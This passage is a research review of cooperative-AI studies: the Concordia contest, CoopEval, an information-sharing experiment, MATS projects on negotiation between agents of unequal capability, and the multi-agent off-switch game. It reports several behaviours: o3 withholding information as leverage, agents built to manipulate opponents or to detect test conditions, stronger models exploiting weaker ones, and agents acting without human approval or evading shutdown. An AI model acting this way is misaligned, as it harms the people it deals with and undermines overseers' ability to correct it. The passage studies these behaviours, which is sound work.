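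The top five entries and the baseline then played one another. Taehun Cha of Korea University won with an agent that had placed fourth in the earlier round. It looked for common ground among the other characters while also considering its own expected profit. Megamind, which had led the earlier round, picked one of several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents. It finished last by Elo, below the baseline, but fourth under three voting methods. Changing the agents' partners changed how the best agents ranked, which supports the organisers' decision to test with unfamiliar partners.

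Agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled more where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The organisers had labelled each setting in advance with the skills they thought it required. Labels such as persuasion, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in expected score. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the contest measures cooperative skill. That evidence is fairly weak, because with only five settings it is hard to separate the effect of a skill from the effects of the settings' other features. For example, every setting except Haggling is labelled as requiring persuasion.

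Several teams also found that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final test, which Smith and colleagues concede may reflect overfitting. Others complained that an agent would say one thing and then do another. Some of these failures probably came from Gemma 2 itself. Because it is a small model from 2024, these results are weak evidence of how well today's agents would do.

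### What a high score shows

The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent does well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. This let them measure cooperation by an agent's own returns, but a selfish agent with good judgement should therefore score well too. In the foundation's terms, a high score is mainly evidence of a capability and much weaker evidence of a disposition. It doesn't show whether the agent would keep cooperating where cheating brought higher returns.

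Low scores are ambiguous too, because an agent may be willing to cooperate but bad at trading. Maeve said she had paid two coins apiece for her apples, then offered them for less. If she was telling the truth about her costs, this was a poor trade, but the summary of her behaviour that Smith and colleagues generated with a language model credited her with "cooperative intent".

Bargaining strength also complicates the score. In the invented example, each agent made a sale that created 4 coins of profit, and A outscored B only because it kept more of that profit and left the buyer less. Resident mode partly guards against this, because copies of a stubborn haggler have to deal with one another and may fail to agree. Bargaining strength also matters in a negotiation project that Hammond mentored at MATS.

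Some entrants also designed their agents around the test itself. Secret Algent tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them. Sherlock switched strategy according to whether it seemed to be in resident or visitor mode. They came 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, so these tactics didn't help them much, but stronger models might use them better. peace_agent's designers described its strategy as manipulating opponents by selectively repeating and altering what they had said.

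Cecilia Tilli made a more general case for caution in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation post that argued against more prisoner's dilemma experiments. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but generalise badly, while rich simulations make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models are also sensitive to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, have probably been trained on text about the classic games, and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

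Tilli proposes breaking cooperation into narrower properties, such as keeping commitments, detecting untrustworthy partners, spite, and skill at deception. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property, and separately study how that property affects group outcomes. She doesn't label the properties good or bad, because their effects depend on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. Researchers would then use simulations like Concordia to test predictions, for example that a group of agents with certain properties will manage a shared resource well. Tilli acknowledges that the results may depend on choosing and defining the right properties. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

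### Changing the rules of the game

Two studies from 2026, neither by Hammond, come closer to separating the possible explanations. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which rules lead self-interested agents to cooperate. They ran six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, through four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

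| Rule | How it works | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see recent moves | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Players change partners but see a partner's recent record | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| Reputation with longer histories | The record also covers the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not applicable |
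| Mediation | Players may let a mediator, whose plan is public, choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Their prisoner's dilemma shows why the rules matter. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, constant cooperation earns an average of 10 points and constant defection only 7. A contract can work even in a single round. For example, if a lone defector has to give the other player 1.5 points, cooperating scores higher whatever the other player does.

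Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with the longer histories can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The large gaps in the table therefore reflect how the models handled each rule. They did especially badly with reputation, cooperating less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record.

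Without any added rule, the newer models defected almost every time. This is weak evidence about their dispositions, since they were following an instruction to maximise their own points. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but not necessarily out of kindness. In some cases it recognised that one move was always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable", which is the kind of accidental cooperation Tilli warned about.

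Contracts also revealed differences in how the models bargained. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues considered it sometimes "overly nice". Contracts are difficult to use in practice because they need someone to enforce them and something to pay with. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders.

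### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each task took two rounds, one to request information and one to submit the finished task, so the ten agents should complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that always requested, shared and submitted completed 204.

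To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When they automated requests, the model mainly had to share what others asked for, so a poor result suggests it failed to cooperate. When they automated sharing, the model only had to ask for information and submit tasks, so a poor result suggests it lacked competence. The figures are percentages of the program's 204 tasks.

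| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share information but bad at the work. OpenAI's o3 was good at the work but unwilling to share, and its private reasoning supports that reading. A search for set phrases found talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though it had nothing to gain by bargaining.

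The case against o3-mini is weaker. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the software made requests on its behalf, which is odd if the change only saved it a step. In the normal setting it had answered about 95% of requests, and its thoughts contained almost no mention of withholding. The flood of automatic requests may have confused it, in which case the test doesn't measure willingness alone. The study's title also suggests more than the data show. General capability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models (r = 0.16), and the sample is too small to rule out a relationship in either direction.

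Yadav and colleagues then tried some remedies. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still only about half of what the simple program achieved. Telling the models the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others request, submit at once) raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Neither change made the models more capable, so both could already have done better. But the success of the instructions suggests that some of the apparent unwillingness was a failure to work out what "cooperate" required.

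## The MATS stream and what its fellows found

Hammond also mentors new researchers at MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research programme with offices in Berkeley and London. According to MATS, the main programme is a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as theory or policy, and then streams, each led by one or more mentors who guide projects on their own research agenda. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one.

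Two projects best show what fellows do with Hammond. One is an experiment on how language models of unequal ability negotiate, and the other is a mathematical study of whether groups of agents let humans switch them off. MATS (2025) names Hammond as the mentor for Joie Zhang's negotiation project, part of a summer cohort of 98 fellows and 57 mentors. He probably supervised the other project too, since he is the last author, which in computer science is usually the supervisor's place. Akash Agrawal did that work at MATS and Soroush Ebadian did it at Pivotal Research, another fellowship programme. Their acknowledgements thank both programmes for funding but name no mentor.

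Several other MATS fellows have links to the Cooperative AI Foundation but had different mentors. The foundation paid $34,147 to support Jinyeop Song and Zora Che, who worked with Max Kleiman-Weiner, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Song developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has in its environment. Che studied how well models judge what they know and what other models know. Chandler Smith, of the Concordia contest, worked with Jesse Clifton, as he notes in the foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

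Hammond also mentors outside MATS. In summer 2025, he advised William L. Anderson on the security of multi-agent systems at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Lab, though Anderson is in Christian Schroeder de Witt's stream at MATS. Hammond helped mentor a fellowship in Africa that accepted about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

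### Negotiating with a stronger agent

Zhang began by asking how more capable language models might exploit weaker ones. Language models can play sophisticated strategies in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but researchers knew little about what happens when one player is much more capable. She planned to look for regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's capability and how far it can persuade weaker models to act against their own interests.

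The project continued after the summer. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a later paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues with Hammond as last author, reports more than 5,000 games played by over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers varied how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted. They measured capability both by how much reasoning a model could do before answering and by its Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers.

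More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of models then at the frontier. Letting an agent reason more did not reliably improve its results.

A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), gives the standards of fairness. For the first two games it uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains over having no deal. For shared projects it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which those who value a project more pay more of its cost. The invented numbers below illustrate the Nash bargaining solution when both agents get 0 if talks fail.

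| Deal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |

Deal B is the fair one by this standard. Suppose two weak agents would settle on A, but agent 1's owner switches to a stronger model, which secures C. The total rises from 6 to 10, but agent 2 is worse off and agent 1 gets 2 more than its fair share. As Zhang and colleagues warn, choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement.

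These results complicate Hammond's expectation that greater capability may make conflict worse. The stronger negotiators missed fewer opportunities for mutual gain, but the division of the gains got worse, which is more a matter of agentic inequality than of conflict in his sense. The experiments are some of the first evidence for the worry about a tenant with a free agent negotiating against a landlord with an expensive one.

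The evidence is less clear on when exploitation is worst. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest when agents divided items or negotiated diplomatic accords, while agents deciding on shared projects had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. In the later paper, treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. Both findings could be true if the measures differ, but they give different impressions of how safe treaty negotiation is. Another version of the abstract for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that under intense competition, more capability doesn't always bring better results. In the thesis's preliminary experiments with more than two agents, stronger agents sometimes increased their advantage by forming coalitions.

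LMArena ratings also measure bargaining ability only indirectly, since they depend on which answers people prefer. A higher-rated model may differ from a lower-rated one in both skill and willingness to press an advantage, and a correlation with the rating can't separate their effects.

### Why one agent might wait

Agrawal's project is about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. It builds on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human would value the result. It has three options:

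- **Act:** carry out the action without asking.
- **Wait:** let the human approve the action or switch the agent off.
- **Off:** switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The agent and the human get the same payoff, u, if the action goes ahead. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting can't hurt, because the human will block the action only when it would do harm. But Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume, as the 2017 work did, that the human sees the action's true value and still sometimes chooses wrongly. The human approves with probability

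e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and wrongly approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. As β approaches 0 the mistakes disappear, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

The agent therefore has to weigh its own possible error against the human's. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it waits exactly when

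|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Here μ is the agent's average estimate of the action's value, |μ| is its size ignoring sign, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the agent's uncertainty. Suppose μ is 2, σ is 3 and β is 2. The limit is 9/4 = 2.25, so the agent waits. If the human becomes more error-prone and β rises to 3, the limit falls to 1.5 and the agent acts without asking. It also acts if β stays at 2 but σ falls to 2, because the limit falls to 1.

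In this model the agent defers because it is unsure what people want, so it has less reason to let them decide as it becomes more confident. If μ were −2 in the last two cases, the agent would switch itself off without asking. Agrawal and colleagues' definition also counts that as a failure of corrigibility, although people will usually worry more about an agent that goes ahead without asking.

### When two agents share an overseer

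The published paper extends the game to several agents that choose at the same time and can't communicate. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every Nash equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. Agrawal and colleagues consider only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random.

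Whether individual corrigibility carries over to the group depends on how the agents' actions combine. It does if the value of both actions together is u₁ + u₂, because agent 2's choice then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's three options and can't change which one is best. If both agents wait, the human's decision about one action doesn't affect the decision about the other. This proof works for any number of agents and any beliefs with well-defined averages.

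The result can fail when values are combined in other ways. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent, and a marketing manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the combined value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Since 0.48 is below the single-agent limit of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were off. The table gives each agent's expected payoff according to its own beliefs, with agent 1's first.

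| | Agent 2: act | Agent 2: wait | Agent 2: off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: act** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1: wait** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1: off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 can do slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), because this stops the manager from running campaign 2 alone, and agent 1 expects that outcome to lose money. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03), for a similar reason. Agent 1 then expects to lose 0.10, but it would lose 0.18 by going back to waiting. Both agents acting is therefore the only pure equilibrium, although both expect to do better if both wait.

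Agrawal and colleagues explain such cases with a rule about marginal contributions. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 should apply the single-agent condition to the amount its own action adds, which here is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1's average estimate of that amount is about 0.38, and the variance of that amount is 0.32 if the agent treats the two campaigns' values as independent. The limit is therefore 0.16, and agent 1 acts. Mixing the campaigns has made agent 1 less uncertain about its contribution, and its pessimism about campaign 2 has made that contribution look larger.

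The failure doesn't need finely chosen numbers, even though the agents in this example are close to the single-agent limit. By the same rule, "act, act" is an equilibrium whenever each agent's optimism about its own campaign, and its matching pessimism about the other's, exceeds 0.3. That covers a good part of the range in which each agent would wait if it were alone.

Agrawal and colleagues call the result for simple addition "knife-edge" because a small departure from addition can break the guarantee. For instance, if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with μ = 0.4 has an effective estimate of 0.55 and stops waiting when the other acts. An agent with μ = 0.1 would still wait, so not every group misbehaves when the guarantee is lost. They also call emergent failures "the norm" across many ways of combining actions, but leave most of the supporting plots to an extended version.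 In one of the cases they do plot, the agents fail by switching themselves off, not by acting without permission.

The paper gives too little emphasis to the human's mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues show that waiting is never worse for an agent if the human is perfectly rational and the agents have no uncertainty. Their payoff formulas imply that the second condition is unnecessary, because a human who always picks the best available option can only gain from having more options. In the advertising example, lowering β from 1 to 0.4 would make each agent wait when the other acts. The manager would then approve a campaign worth 1 about 92% of the time, up from 73%. In this model, improving the human's judgement is therefore a remedy, as is improving the agents.

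### Two nations and a bad equilibrium

Agrawal and colleagues used a more dramatic example in their preprint, in which two nations have AI systems that respond to cyber threats, and both systems detect a weakness in the world's undersea cables. Acting at once secures a nation's own infrastructure but interferes with the other's response, whereas waiting gives the governments time to coordinate.

| | System 2: act | System 2: wait | System 2: off |
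|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1: act** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1: wait** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1: off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting, 4 by acting and 0 by switching off, so it waits. The same is true of system 2 when system 1 is off, and both are individually corrigible. When both are running, "wait, wait" is an equilibrium, because each system gets 6 and would get only 4 if it acted instead. But "act, act" is also an equilibrium, because each system gets 3 and would get only 2 if it waited instead.

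The preprint calls the pair collectively incorrigible because this second equilibrium exists. That is correct by its definition, which is sensible for a safety guarantee because an engineer would want to rule out the bad outcome, but is a poor basis for predicting what the systems will do. Both do better at "wait, wait", and if each expects the other either to act or to wait, acting is the better choice only when the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. The preprint reaches the bad outcome by assuming that cautious developers expect the worst of their rivals, which may well happen in a crisis but doesn't follow from the payoffs.

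The cyber example also lies outside the paper's model, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. In the model, one human oversees all the agents and everyone gets the same actual payoff, but the two nations are separate principals with partly conflicting interests. The published version replaced the cyber example with the advertising campaigns, which make a stronger case because they fit the model and "wait, wait" isn't an equilibrium in them. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on agents choosing the worse of two equilibria.

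The advertising example has its own weakness. Each agent knows that the other is optimistic about its own campaign, but neither treats this as a reason to revise its estimate. Agents that shared their data might come to agree, which would remove much of the reason to act first. Agrawal and colleagues treat beliefs as fixed and leave learning to later work.

The Cooperative AI Foundation now cites the paper in its guidance for researchers as an example of "coordination to resist modification or shutdown", part of a list of dangerous abilities that groups might have and individuals might lack. That overstates the result, because the agents in the model don't coordinate. Each acts separately to pre-empt what the others and the human might do, unlike the OpenAI agents of 2026, which used a shared message board. The paper also has no experiments with language models, which may not weigh their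 options in this way.

Apart from the result for simple addition, the analysis covers only two agents, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether larger groups would fail more often or coordinate more easily. They suggest that it might help to let the agents communicate, or to have one move first and show that it is willing to wait. In the cyber example, having one move first would work whichever system it was, because each prefers to wait once it knows the other is waiting. In the advertising example, it works only if agent 1 goes first. If agent 1 visibly waits, agent 2 waits too, and agent 1 gets 0.39 instead of the −0.10 it would get by acting first. If agent 2 goes first and waits, agent 1 acts anyway, so agent 2 does better to act from the start.
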